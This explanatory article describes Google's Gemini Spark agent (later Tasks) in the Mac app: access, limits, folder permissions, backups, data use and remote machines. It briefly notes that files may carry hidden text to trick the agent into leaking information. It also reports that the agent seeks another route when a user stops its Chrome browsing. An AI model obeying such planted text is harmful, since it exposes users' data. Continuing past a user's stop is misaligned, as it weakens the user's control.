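# Gemini Spark in the Gemini app for Mac

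## What Gemini Spark is and who can use it on a Mac

Gemini Spark is a personal AI agent in the Gemini app, which people use to access Google's Gemini AI models. It handles tasks that take several steps, such as sorting a folder of documents or planning a trip. Google announced it on 19 May 2026 and began releasing it in the Gemini app for Mac on 30 June, where it could read and change files on the user's computer. Since October 2026, Google has called it Tasks in Gemini. It is a different product from Google Tasks, a to-do list app.

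### What makes it an agent

Spark is an AI agent, a program in which an AI model plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Asked to tidy a Downloads folder on a Mac, Spark moves the files, whereas a chatbot would only give advice. Google's announcement of 19 May 2026, *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help*, described a shift from an assistant that answers questions to an "active partner that does real work on your behalf".

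On the product's web page, *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, Google draws the line slightly differently, saying that standard chatbots wait for a prompt while Tasks can act proactively under the user's direction. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because Gemini's ordinary chat already had scheduled actions, which automate certain actions without a fresh prompt, and chats can also use outside services such as Dropbox. The difference is largely one of degree, in that an agent takes more steps between the request and the result and chooses most of them itself.

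Three terms recur throughout Google's documentation. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, the main help page, glosses them as the what, the when and the how, and its examples all happen to suit one business traveller:

- A **task** is a goal the user hands to the agent. Example: "Plan and manage my business trip to London."
- A **schedule** is an instruction to run a task at a set time or when an event occurs. Example: if the flight is delayed, notify the traveller and propose a new itinerary.
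- A **skill** is a set of reusable instructions that tell the agent how to do a kind of task and which tools to use. Example: a "Travel Booking" skill, which the agent could combine with an email-writing skill to rebook the hotel room and send a confirmation.

Each task has its own thread, which looks like a chat. A work panel beside the thread lists the steps the agent has finished, the current step and those it still plans to take. The panel also shows the files the agent has read or updated and any schedules for the task. The user can add instructions in the thread or stop the task while the agent is working. Skills also work in ordinary Gemini chats, and Google is moving users to them from Gems, its older way of customising the chatbot.

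### How Spark came to the Mac

The Mac app is slightly older than Spark. Google released it on 15 April 2026, well after OpenAI and Anthropic had released theirs, as MacRumors' *Google Launches Native Gemini AI App for Mac* noted. Pressing Option and Space opened it over whatever the user was doing. It could generate images and video, review files and look at any window the user chose to share. For example, it could explain a spreadsheet on the screen, but it could not reorganise the folder containing it. Google called the app a first step towards a proactive desktop assistant.

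Five weeks later, at its annual I/O developer conference, Google announced Spark, an agent that ran on Google's own computers and worked mainly with online services such as Gmail and Google Docs. It was at first separate from the Mac app. Trusted testers got Spark that week, and Google planned a beta the following week for US subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan. Google also promised to bring Spark to the Mac app over the summer, where it would help with local files.

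Spark's predecessor was Gemini Agent, an experimental feature that Google launched in November 2025 for US Ultra subscribers aged 18 and over. According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, it could categorise emails and draft replies, do research in a live web browser and make restaurant reservations. Spark does much the same work for the same customers. jetstream.blog's *Gemini Agent Rebrands to "Gemini Spark"* reported that code in a version of Google's Android app pointed to a change of name from Gemini Agent to Spark. Google's announcement of Spark does not mention Gemini Agent and presents Spark as new. A renaming looks likely, but labels in an app's code cannot show how much of the older software Google kept.

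### The launch of 30 June

Google's *Gemini Spark updates* post announced the Mac release along with other changes. Spark could now sort the PDFs in a Mac's Downloads folder into specific folders, or build a budget spreadsheet from invoices saved on the computer and update it on a schedule. It would have access only to files the user had given it permission to use. Google said the ability to start a task on the Mac from a phone was "coming soon."

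In the same post, Google also announced general updates to Spark. It added connections to Google Tasks, Google Keep, Canva, Dropbox, Instacart, OpenTable and Zillow Rentals, and opened Spark to other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use outside tools and data. Spark could also watch news, finance, sport and other topics for events. The new connected apps went to the web and mobile versions first and were due on the Mac "in the coming weeks".

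Google released the Mac version as a beta only for Ultra subscribers aged 18 and over, starting in the United States. Google's post gave no price. PPC Land, a trade news site covering digital marketing, put Ultra at $99.99 a month and noted that the release left out subscribers to Google AI Pro, who pay $19.99. Using Spark on a Mac therefore cost at least $1,200 or so a year, five times the price of Pro. When the Mac app came out in April, MacRumors listed Ultra at $249.99 a month. By July the plan had more than one price, and Engadget's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant* gave the range as $100 to $200. Google AI Plus, the cheapest paid plan, cost $7.99 in April and did not include Spark.

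Google's change log, *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), lists the Mac release, along with schedules and skills, under 30 June. Many accounts date the launch to July, mostly because of the hour at which the news came out. Moon's *Gemini Spark comes to Google's Gemini app for macOS* (2026) appeared on the technology site Engadget at 11:29 pm Eastern time on 30 June, when it was already 1 July in Europe. MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026) appeared on 1 July and reported that Google had launched the feature "today". The log dates Google Tasks, Google Keep and custom MCP connections to 29 June, Canva, Instacart and OpenTable to 1 July, and Dropbox and Zillow to 7 July. Starting tasks from another device followed on 14 July.

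### What the user needs

The Mac app runs only on Macs with Apple Silicon, Apple's own processors, and not on older Intel Macs. Google's *Use the Gemini app on Mac* also lists macOS Sequoia (15.0) or later, at least 8 GB of memory, 200 MB of free disk space and an internet connection as requirements. At launch, Spark needed version 1.80.15.516 of the app or later, according to MacRumors.

Spark has stricter account rules than the Mac app. A person can open the app with a work or school account if an administrator has enabled Gemini. According to Google's July help page *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, Spark required a personal Google Account, a qualifying subscription and a minimum age of 18. Users also had to leave on Keep Activity, a setting under which Google stores a record of what they do in Gemini. People who turn this setting off can still chat with Gemini, but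 they could not use Spark under those rules.

### How access widened

After the launch, Google extended Spark to more countries and cheaper plans, usually in separate steps. On 14 July it opened Spark to Ultra subscribers in most of the world. Two days later it added Pro subscribers, but only in the United States and only in English. 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolling out to Google AI Pro users in the US* reported that Pro members elsewhere would get it "soon", and Google then extended access country by country. Pro subscribers in Malaysia gained access in July, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026). In a 29 July announcement for Australia, also titled *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), Google promised access over the following few weeks.

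*Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) reports that Google changed the name from Spark to Tasks in October. The Gemini app gained a switch at the same time. The user changes it from Chat to Task and types the job into the same box as any other prompt, whereas Spark previously had its own page. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google introduced this task mode five weeks before 17 November, and notes that Google's post about it named only Pro and Ultra subscribers. Google's main help page still used the name "Gemini Spark" in late October.

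On 17 November, Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) that Tasks was now free in six countries. Some new abilities, including phone calls to businesses, started only in the United States. In the latest expansion, at the start of December, Google added 184 more markets, according to *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026).

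| Date (2026) | Change in access | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Google announces Spark; trusted testers get it that week | Google |
| Late May | Beta for Ultra subscribers in the US | 9to5Google |
| 17 June | More countries; Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Nigeria, South Korea, Switzerland, the UK and the European Economic Area still excluded | Google |
| 30 June | Mac beta for US Ultra subscribers aged 18 and over | Google |
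| 14 July | Ultra subscribers wherever the Gemini app works, except Nigeria, Switzerland, the UK and the European Economic Area | Google |
| 16 July | Pro subscribers in the US, in English | Google |
| October | Chat/Task switch and the name Tasks, for Pro and Ultra subscribers | Rijo, Steele |
| 17 November | Free use in Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and the US | Rijo |
| By 3 December | Free use in 184 more markets; Europe still excluded | Simons |

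The last two rows describe free use. Simons writes that Tasks had been limited to six countries. That is true of free accounts, but Ultra subscribers in many other places had been able to pay for the agent since June or July.

Google still does not offer the agent in most of Europe, though a Mac owner in Berlin or London can download the Gemini app and chat with it. Google's lists of exclusions in June, July and October all included the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom, at every price. Woodward wrote at the time of the December expansion that Google hoped to enable Tasks for Europe "next", but gave no date. Simons attributes the delay to European privacy rules. That is plausible, but Google's announcements don't give this reason, and it would not explain the exclusion of Nigeria. It is unclear whether Nigeria is among the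 184 new markets.

### Whether free users get the Mac file features

Google has not made clear whether free access to Tasks includes work on files stored on a Mac. On its Tasks page, it offers free help with calendars, expense reports and inboxes but does not mention files on a Mac, and it notes in the small print that features and platform capabilities may vary by region and tier. In August, Google stated on its page for the Mac app, *Gemini for macOS*, that the app was free but that Spark's work on local files was "rolling out first in English" to Ultra users aged 18 and over in supported countries. Spark on the Mac had therefore expanded beyond the United States but still required the top plan.

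It is unclear whether Pro subscribers can use Spark on a Mac. The July help page on schedules required only a Pro plan in the United States and listed the Mac app among the places where Spark was available, which suggests that an American Pro subscriber could use it there. The August page named only Ultra. Google may have given Pro subscribers Spark in the Mac app without the ability to work on local files, or one of the pages may have been out of date. Ultra is the only plan for which Google has plainly promised the file features. Anyone on a cheaper plan, or none, may want to check that the app offers to connect a folder before relying on those features.

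### Usage limits

A subscription buys a larger but still limited allowance of work. Since May 2026, the Gemini app has measured that allowance by the amount of computing used, according to *Gemini Notebook switching to compute-based usage limits, like Gemini app* (Li, 2026). A short question uses little, while a long task uses a lot because the model may have to read many documents and take dozens of steps. According to Google's help page, usage depends on the number and complexity of requests, but the page gives no figure for a typical task, so subscribers cannot work out in advance how many folders they can have sorted with a month's allowance.

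If the user has reached the usage limit when a schedule is due, the schedule does not run. The limits cover Gemini's tools and features generally, so a day of heavy chatting could in principle block a report scheduled for that evening. The July and October help pages also allowed at most 15 tasks to run at once, and any schedule that came due at that cap did not run. The July page set a maximum of 50 active schedules. According to *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries* (Kowalski, 2026), an article on the small technology site Meikuio, schedules on free accounts run at most once a day. Paying subscribers could set hourly ones.

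Google can also change the size of the allowance. McNeal (2026), in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits*, reported on 4 December that Ultra subscribers had noticed a sharp drop after the limits reset on 1 December. One user had measured usage before and after the reset, in units based on Google's prices for developers. By that measure, the larger of two Ultra plans, known as 20x, fell from about 2,200 units a week to nearly 1,300, and the smaller, 5x, fell to 325. The two later figures match the four-to-one ratio implied by the plans' names, which makes the measurements somewhat more credible, though they come from only one customer. An introductory discount on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the models available to these subscribers, had also ended on 30 November, which could account for part of the drop. The complaints came mainly from people using Gemini to write software,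 so they do not show how many fewer tasks an Ultra subscriber can now run on a Mac.

### When a subscription ends

Someone who cancels, or downgrades to a plan without Spark, loses access to Spark and its tasks and schedules, but Google keeps the data. Any task already running finishes, and schedules pause until the person subscribes again. In July, Google switched off skills when a subscription lapsed, but by October people could still use them in ordinary chats.

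Google wrote those rules when only paying subscribers could use the agent. In countries where Tasks is now free, a lapsed subscriber presumably drops to the free version instead of losing the agent. It is less clear what happens to an hourly schedule, since the free version allows only one run a day, or to a task that depends on files on the Mac.

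## How the agent reads and changes files on the Mac

The agent works on local files in connected folders, which are folders on the Mac that the user has given it permission to use. It can read, edit, rename and move the documents in these folders, and use their contents to create new documents. It cannot open folders that the user has not connected, a limit Google presents as a privacy measure.

### From linking a folder to checking the result

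The user links a folder, then describes the job in the text box. In the launch version of the Mac app, users chose folders from a new Spark tab in the sidebar, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolling out to macOS app for local tasks, automation* (2026). Users can also upload single files to a task. The agent gets a copy of an uploaded file but can change the original files in a connected folder.

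The agent shows its planned steps, but Google does not promise that it will always wait for the user's approval. In a sample prompt for tidying connected folders, reproduced by 9to5Google, the user tells the agent to "show me your organization plan first" and to ask where the files should go. Anyone who wants to approve the steps first should probably include a similar request.

AppleInsider reported that Spark moves files on the Mac itself, much as a person using the computer would. In May, before the launch, 9to5Google's *Gemini readies agent to drive your Mac and ‘organize your files’* described sample prompts hidden in the app. One was for batch-renaming hundreds of files using their metadata (details such as the date a file was created). Another was for turning a folder of invoices or reports into a Google Sheet.

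It is unclear whether the agent can delete local files. Google mentions organising and renaming them, and its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* mentions editing them, but Google does not mention deleting them. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, the August version of Google's main help page for the agent, does list deletion among the agent's abilities for files in Google Drive. The omission for local files may be deliberate, but it does not guarantee that the agent can't delete them. AppleInsider warned that AI agents in general can delete an important file by mistake.

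Afterwards, the user can check the list of files in the task's work panel and click one to open it. Google does not say that this list records each file's old name and location, so it would be sensible to have the agent save those details before a big reorganisation. Without them, a user who dislikes the result may struggle to put everything back.

### Three separate permissions

Before the agent changes a file, up to three permissions can apply: one in macOS, one in the Gemini app and one for the particular action.

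The macOS permissions apply to the Gemini app as a whole. macOS may ask the user before it lets an app open the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder, and the user can change the answer later in System Settings under Privacy & Security. The same menu has a broader permission called Accessibility, which lets an app read and operate other programs. Google tells users to turn it on if they want Gemini to "access all files saved in a shared local folder". That instruction comes from an answer about sharing a window with the chatbot, so connected folders may not need Accessibility. In May, before Google released the file features, 9to5Google expected them to use it. A user who only wants some files sorted could try leaving Accessibility off first.

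The list of connected folders is Google's own restriction, and it can be narrower than the one in macOS. If someone lets the Gemini app open Documents but connects only the Invoices folder inside it, macOS does not stop the app from opening the rest of Documents, so the user relies on Google's software to keep the agent inside Invoices. Google does not say whether connecting a folder includes its subfolders, but users should assume it does, since the agent sorts files into them. It is therefore safer to connect a small folder than a large one that contains it.

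The last permission is the user's confirmation of a particular action. Google's help page says the agent is designed to ask before "certain actions", including sending messages, making purchases and "modifying your data". Renaming a file seems to count as modifying data, but Google does not specify whether the agent asks once per batch or once per file. Google's *Download Gemini for desktop* goes further and invites users to "approve every action with one tap". Approving 200 file moves one by one would take about as long as sorting the files by hand, so a single approval for the batch seems more likely.

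Users can also reduce how often Gemini asks for permission. Google lists four choices: "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". It describes them as browser and app permissions, and it is unclear whether they cover changes in connected folders. If they do, someone who picks "Always allow" would lose a chance to catch a mistake before it happens.

### What unlinking a folder does

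The user can unlink a folder from the sidebar at any time, and the agent then loses access to it. Unlinking does not undo changes the agent has already made. Google says that files the agent has created or updated remain even after the user turns it off completely, so files it has moved presumably stay where they are too.

Unlinking a folder probably does not erase what the agent has already read from it, either. When a user disconnects an online service such as Dropbox, Google keeps any information from that service already in the user's Gemini activity. Google gives no separate rule for folders, but a summary of a local contract in an old task thread is likely to remain there until the user deletes it. Google also does not explain what happens if someone unlinks a folder while a task is using it, but users can avoid that situation by stopping the task first.

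### Backups and recovery

The Mac app tries to back up files in connected folders, judging by a setting called "Alert when a backup fails" that 9to5Google found in the launch version. With the setting on, as it is by default, the agent asks for the user's approval before continuing a task if it cannot back up a file. If the user turns the setting off, the agent presumably continues without a backup.

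Relying on these backups without testing them would be unwise. Google does not explain in its launch post, main help page or privacy notice where the app keeps the copies, how long it keeps them or how a user restores one. It is also unclear whether the app copies every file in a task or only those whose contents it is about to change. The most likely place for instructions is Google's help article *Assign tasks in the Gemini app on Mac*. A cautious user could connect a folder with one unimportant document, ask the agent to change it, and then try to restore the original.

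Google gives much more detailed instructions for Gemini CLI, a tool that programmers control by typing commands. According to Google's documentation, users can turn on a feature that saves snapshots of a project's files on their own computer, then use the command "/restore" to return all the files to their earlier state. Google has not said that the Mac app works the same way.

macOS has its own safety net, though it has gaps. Many Mac apps save earlier versions of a document automatically, at least every hour, as Apple's *View and restore past versions of documents on Mac* explains. To recover one, the user opens the document, chooses File > Revert To > Browse All Versions, finds the right version and clicks Restore. This depends on the app that saved the document. If the agent edits a file without going through such an app, macOS may not have a recent version.

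Moving a document can also erase its old versions. The Eclectic Light Company's *How macOS versions help you recover from errors* (2022) found that renaming a document or moving it within the same volume (a disk, or part of one, that the Mac treats as separate) keeps its old versions. Deleting it, moving it to another volume, or moving it to or from iCloud, Apple's online storage, removes them. Many people keep their Desktop folder in iCloud, so asking the agent to move documents there from Downloads could erase the documents' version history.

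Versions also preserve only a document's contents, so they cannot undo a bad sorting job. A full backup made before the task starts, for example with Apple's Time Machine, covers both problems. Users can also connect a folder of duplicates and keep the originals somewhere the agent cannot reach.

### Example: sorting 200 PDFs

The following version of Google's PDF-sorting example uses invented files and amounts.

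Suppose a self-employed designer has 200 PDFs in Downloads. She links the folder and asks the agent to sort them by type. The agent proposes this arrangement:

| Folder | Number of PDFs (invented) |
|---|---|
| Invoices | 80 |
| Receipts | 50 |
| Bank statements | 40 |
| Manuals | 20 |
| Travel | 10 |

The plan looks reasonable, but four files are in the wrong place. Three of the 80 "invoices" are quotes, worth $2,400 in total, for work she never ordered. Quotes and invoices look alike, since both have a company's name, a list of items and a total. The agent has also put a real $600 invoice for a printer repair in Manuals, because most of its pages are care instructions.

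The agent has sorted 98% of the files correctly. If the designer only wanted a tidier folder, the errors would hardly matter, because the PDFs are unchanged and she can drag them to the right place. But if she has the agent build a budget spreadsheet from the new Invoices folder, as in Google's other example, the budget will include $2,400 she never owed and omit $600 she did owe, making her recorded costs $1,800 too high. She may also forget to pay for the repair.

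The work panel would list the four misplaced files along with all the others, so it would not reveal the problem. She is more likely to notice the mistakes if she asks for a detailed plan first, since a summary such as "Invoices: 80 files" would hide them. She could write: "List every PDF with the folder you propose and a short reason. Mark any you are unsure about. Don't move anything until I approve the list."

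She would then notice a file called "kitchen-quote.pdf" under Invoices, and the reasons would help her check one like "scan_0417.pdf", whose name doesn't describe its contents. The agent may also be confident about a wrong answer, so checking only the files it marks as uncertain isn't enough. Since the budget depends on the invoices, she should look through all 80 and skim the other folders for any that are missing. That is still much less work than sorting 200 files by hand.

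Google does not explain whether the agent opens every PDF or relies on names and metadata when it can. The agent would have to read a file named something like "scan_0417.pdf" to identify its contents, so it might read 40 bank statements while sorting this designer's files.

### What Google does with the contents of files

The agent can open only files in connected folders, but at least some of what it reads there leaves the Mac. The figures in Google's budget example end up in Google Sheets, an online service, and Google's privacy notice says that Gemini uses information from connected folders to carry out tasks. Google does not specify whether the app uploads whole files or only the parts a task needs, or whether it can move a file without sending any of its contents.

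To complete a task, Gemini also shares information it considers necessary with services outside Google. According to the privacy notice, this may include data from connected folders. For example, if someone asks the agent to fill in an online form using a local document, the website receives the details the agent enters. A file may also contain hidden text meant to trick the agent into sending information elsewhere.

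Google may use the contents of connected folders to train its AI models, and human reviewers may see them. The privacy notice does not state this specifically for connected folders, but it applies Google's general Gemini rules to data from tasks, and those rules allow both training and human review. Google lists no exception for connected folders, as it does for some other material. For instance, it does not train its models on transcripts of phone calls that Gemini makes for the user, and it does not use files added to a Gemini notebook "directly" for training.

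Google removes the link to the user's account before it sends chats to outside reviewers. This protects users less with documents such as bank statements, which have the customer's name on them. Google also asks people not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see, but a user who connects a folder can share such information without typing it. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads.

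Users usually opt out of training by turning off Keep Activity, which stops Google from training its models on new chats unless the user sends feedback. But Spark did not work with the setting off, and Google still requires it for the agent's remote browser and computer, according to its October privacy notice. Users therefore cannot rely on this opt-out while the agent works on their files.

The other controls each do only part of the job:

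| What the user does | Effect on the agent | Effect on data Google already has |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinks a folder | It loses access to that folder | Google describes none |
| Turns the agent off | It loses access to all connected folders, and schedules pause | Google deletes data from the remote browser and remote computer, but not chats |
| Turns off Keep Activity | The remote browser and computer stop being available | Past activity stays until the user deletes it or it expires |
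| Deletes Gemini activity | None described | Google deletes the activity, but keeps material that reviewers have seen for up to three years |

By default, Google deletes activity automatically after 18 months. The user can change this to three months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Deleting activity does not remove files from the remote computer, a machine in Google's data centres that the agent uses for some tasks. The user has to clear those files separately in the Task settings.

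These rules matter especially for people who do paid work on their own Macs. Google may apply different data rules to work and school accounts, but Spark required a personal account. If an employee connects a folder of company documents to Spark, Google's consumer rules apply to those documents, even if the employer has agreed to different terms with Google.

For a single confidential document, an ordinary chat gives the user more control than the agent does. The user can turn off Keep Activity, upload the file and ask for a summary. Google then keeps the chat for 72 hours and does not use it for training unless the user sends feedback. Human reviewers may still see the chat for safety reasons. The chatbot cannot rename or move the original file.

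## What runs on Google's computers

The AI model that plans each task runs in Google's data centres, where the agent also has its own computer and web browser. The Mac provides the files in connected folders and the window where the user gives instructions.

At launch, Google described Spark as running on "dedicated virtual machines on Google Cloud" (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026), so that it could keep working after the user closed a laptop. A virtual machine is a computer made out of software. One physical computer can run many of them, each separate from the others.

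Digital Applied contrasts this design with Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, which run mainly on the user's device. It argues that Apple's approach limits the harm from a mistaken action because Apple's AI acts only within the app the user has open. But that protection comes from confining the AI to one app, since an agent that ran entirely on a Mac could still rename the wrong files. The clearer benefit of Google's design is that a long research task can finish overnight while the Mac is off.

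### How the agent works through a task

The agent works in a loop. The model reads the goal and picks a tool, such as a Gmail search or a web browser. Other software runs the tool and returns the result. The model reads the result and picks the next tool, and this repeats until it finishes the task, needs something from the user or stops without finishing.

Suppose someone asks how much last month's electricity bill was. The agent might go through these steps:

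1. It searches Gmail and finds only a notice that the bill is ready on the supplier's website.
2. It opens the website in a browser and reaches a sign-in page.
3. It asks the user to sign in.
4. It opens the bill, reads the amount and reports it in the task thread.

The model chose this sequence as it worked, and it used the browser only because the email did not contain the bill. This flexibility lets the agent handle obstacles the user did not foresee, but the user can't know in advance every website and service the agent will use.

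Running on Google's computers makes the agent slightly harder to stop. According to Google's October help page, if the user stops it from browsing in Chrome, the agent looks for another way to continue, and may switch to a different browser or tool or abandon the task. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click Stop in the agent's text box.

### The models and Antigravity

At launch, Google named two components of Spark: Gemini 3.5 Flash, its newly released AI model, and Antigravity, its software for running agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s new Gemini Spark is an always-on AI agent* (2026), Spark used Antigravity to coordinate its agents. In the loop described above, Gemini 3.5 Flash would choose each step, and Antigravity would run the tools and return the results.

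The software developer Willison (2026) found the mention of Antigravity confusing because Google's website used the name for four different things: a desktop app, a command-line tool, a code editor and a kit for building agents. Willison guessed that Spark might run on a program inside that kit. Çevik and Schmid's *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API* describes a service for developers, the "Antigravity agent", that sounds closer to Spark. It reasons, uses tools and runs code in a temporary Linux environment, and, like Spark, is built on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google has not said how much Spark shares with this service.

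When Google made Tasks free in six countries on 17 November, it gave free users a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which it had released five days earlier. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) describes Hydrogen as a fast, cheap model that ranks below Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google reserves for longer and harder reasoning.

A cheap model matters because an agent uses a lot of computing. At each step, the model generally has to process the goal and the earlier results again. Rojas gives Hydrogen's price as $1.50 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. At that price, a task that used 200,000 tokens, an invented but plausible figure, would cost 30 cents. Running it once a day would cost about $9 a month, and running it every hour would cost about $216. Google's own costs are presumably lower than the prices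 it charges developers, but the gap between daily and hourly runs helps explain why free accounts can run a schedule only once a day.

It is unclear which model paying subscribers get in Tasks. In its announcement, Google mentioned Hydrogen in connection with the free rollout. Ultra subscribers can use Carbon in Gemini, so they may be able to choose it for tasks too. But Google designed Hydrogen partly for agents and may have given everyone the same model.

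### The remote computer and remote browser

The agent can run code on the remote computer. For example, it could write a short program to add up a column of figures, which is more reliable than having the model do the arithmetic. The remote computer also runs the remote browser, which the user can watch by clicking the "Remote computer" icon at the top of the task thread or by opening it from the work panel. The user can click "Take over task" to control the browser directly and "Go back to Gemini" to return control to the agent.

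This browser is separate from the one on the Mac, so it does not start out signed in to the user's accounts. The agent stops when it reaches a sign-in page. By October, it could ask permission to use "Sign in with Google" on websites that offered it, an option that was not in Google's August instructions. On other sites, the user has to take over and sign in by hand. Google tells users to type passwords and payment details into the web page and never into the task thread. This keeps passwords out of the chat, but they still pass through a browser on Google's machine.

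In November, Woodward wrote that Gemini operates in "secure, hardware-isolated virtual machines", a passage that らぼまる's *Google、Gemini 4 Hydrogenを無料展開 複雑タスク対応* (2026) reproduces in English. With hardware isolation, the computer's processor helps keep virtual machines separate, so a program in one should not be able to read another's memory. Google's earlier word "dedicated" suggests that customers do not share a virtual machine, but it does not specify whether an account keeps the same one or gets a new one for each task.

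Google has published more detail about Agent Compute Engine, a service for businesses that it announced on 22 October. According to Le Fil IA's *Google Cloud lance Agent Compute Engine* (2026), an AI-written summary of another site's article, the service gives each agent session its own small virtual machine and disk. Google divides the agent into a "brain", the software that calls the model, and "hands", the virtual machine that runs code and browsers. The brain stays outside the virtual machine, which should make it difficult for a harmful program that the agent runs by mistake to tamper with the brain.

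Google has not said whether Tasks uses this service. EconoTimes' *Google Cloud Plans Preview of Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (2026) reported that Google's "Gemini work agent" already used it, which probably refers to a version for businesses. The consumer agent may use it too. Google describes both the consumer agent and the service as hardware-isolated, and *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* (Venkatapathy and Jnagal, 2026) explains that Google built the service because existing systems could not handle hundreds of millions of agents. Few products other than a free consumer app would need that many.

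### Chrome auto browse

On 30 July, Google gave Spark a feature called Chrome auto browse, first in the United States. It let Spark use the Chrome browser on the user's own computer and work in accounts where the user had already signed in. *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) gives the examples of scheduling visits to apartments the user has saved and starting to book a flight.

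The two browsers differ mainly in whose accounts they can reach and in what happens when the Mac is unavailable:

| | Remote browser | Chrome auto browse |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Google's data centres | The user's Mac |
| Accounts it can use | Those the user has signed in to on the remote browser | Those the user has signed in to in Chrome, plus saved logins with permission |
| If the Mac is asleep or off | The task continues, but stops if a site requires a login | Browsing stops, and the agent may switch to the remote browser |
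| Where browsing data stays | The remote browser | Chrome on the Mac |

In the electricity example, auto browse could open the bill immediately if the user had already signed in to the supplier's website in Chrome. If the user then closed the Mac, the agent might start again in the remote browser, but without the Chrome login. It would probably stop at the sign-in page unless the user had signed in to the site in that browser during an earlier task. The agent is therefore more likely to finish such a job unattended if the Mac stays awake with Chrome open, or if the user signs in through the remote browser beforehand.

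Auto browse can also sign in to a website with a login saved in Google Password Manager, if the user agrees. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the password manager does not share the password with Gemini. This prevents the model from repeating the password elsewhere, but the agent can still act in the account after signing in. Users can withdraw permission to sign in to individual websites in the password manager's settings, under "Gemini can sign in for you".

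Auto browse leaves a clearer record than the remote browser does. Chrome puts an icon on the tab the agent is using and later marks the sites it visited in the browsing history. Users can turn auto browse off for a particular computer in Chrome's settings.

A Mac owner who normally uses Safari would need Chrome for auto browse. It is unclear whether the Mac app can start it. Google states that "only Gemini Spark in desktop Chrome" can use it, which could mean that the user has to start the task in Chrome, or only that the browsing has to take place there. Google also limits multi-step requests in Chrome to 20 a day for Pro subscribers and 200 for Ultra, but does not specify whether browsing for a Spark task counts towards that limit.

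### What Google saves between sessions

Google has given two different descriptions of what happens to the remote machine after a task. In May, it told business customers that every Spark task ran in "a fresh, strictly isolated, ephemeral VM", meaning a new, temporary virtual machine. This was meant to stop data from one session overlapping with another, according to the passage Willison quoted. But on its consumer help page, Google says it saves data from both the remote browser and the remote computer "for future sessions for your convenience".

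These statements most likely describe different products. Google wrote the first for companies that use Google Cloud, and the same passage covers company controls on data leaving the agent. The help page is for users of the consumer Gemini app. Google probably did not change its consumer policy after May, because it also saved remote browser data for Gemini Agent, Spark's predecessor.

Both statements could also be true of the same machines if Google creates a new virtual machine for each task and then copies the saved data onto it. Even then, consumers would not get the separation between sessions that Google promised businesses. Anyone using the agent with a personal account should assume that data remains after a task ends.

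The saved browser data includes cookies, small files that can keep someone signed in to a website. This is convenient for a task that checks the same account every week, but the agent may still have access to an account long after the task that needed it has ended. Google may delete this data automatically to protect the user's privacy, but it doesn't say when. It doesn't mention automatically deleting files on the remote computer.

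To delete the data, the user opens gemini.google.com on a computer, clicks "Settings & help" and then opens the agent's settings. The remote browser and "remote code execution", Google's name for the files and data on the remote computer, have separate Delete buttons, and using one leaves the other's data in place. These labels are from October and may have changed since.

Turning the agent off in the app's settings may be the simplest way to clear both without leaving the Mac app. Paused tasks and schedules resume when the user turns it back on. Turning the agent off does not delete browsing data from Chrome on the Mac, so the user has to delete that in Chrome.

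Google recommends deleting saved data after sensitive sessions. A good time would be after the agent has used a bank's website or worked on tax documents. The user only has to sign in again the next time.

### Connected apps and MCP

The agent can use some online services through connected apps instead of a browser. It sends a request directly to the service and receives the information it needs. This is usually faster than navigating a website and less likely to fail when a button on the site has moved.

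Many of these connections are to Google's own services. The October list includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Keep, Google Tasks, Photos, YouTube and Maps, as well as Google's flight and hotel searches. The agent can act in these services as well as read from them. In Calendar, for instance, it can suggest times when everyone is free and move or cancel a meeting.

Users may have to reverse unwanted changes to their Google documents or calendar themselves. To undo an action, Google tells users to follow the link in the agent's confirmation message and make the changes in the relevant service. This is easy for one calendar event but tedious for 50. The agent can also change private to-do items in Google Tasks in bulk without asking first, so vague requests such as "clean up my list" are best avoided there.

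For other services, Google supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A service that uses MCP gives the agent a list of tools, with a description of each and the details it requires. A restaurant-booking service might offer a tool called "find a table" that needs a date, a time and the number of guests. The model chooses the tool and fills in the details, and the service sends back the available tables. The model can then pick one or ask the user to choose.

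Users can also connect MCP services that Google has not added itself. This is most useful to people whose employer or favourite app already provides one. Users have to trust whoever runs the service, since the operator receives the information the agent sends.

Google brought services such as Dropbox and OpenTable to the web and mobile versions before the Mac app. Early Mac users could work with local files in the app, but they might have had to open Gemini in a web browser to book a restaurant through OpenTable. A task that combined a local folder with Dropbox might have had to wait until the Mac app could connect to Dropbox. Google did not give an exact date for the Mac connections, and its October list of apps does not distinguish between the Mac and the web.

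Google's change log dates the MCP connections to Canva, OpenTable and Instacart to 1 July, but SiliconANGLE reported that they had launched on 19 May. Google's date is probably right for Spark users, because SiliconANGLE also reported that Spark would get connections to outside companies "soon". It may have mistaken an announcement for a release.

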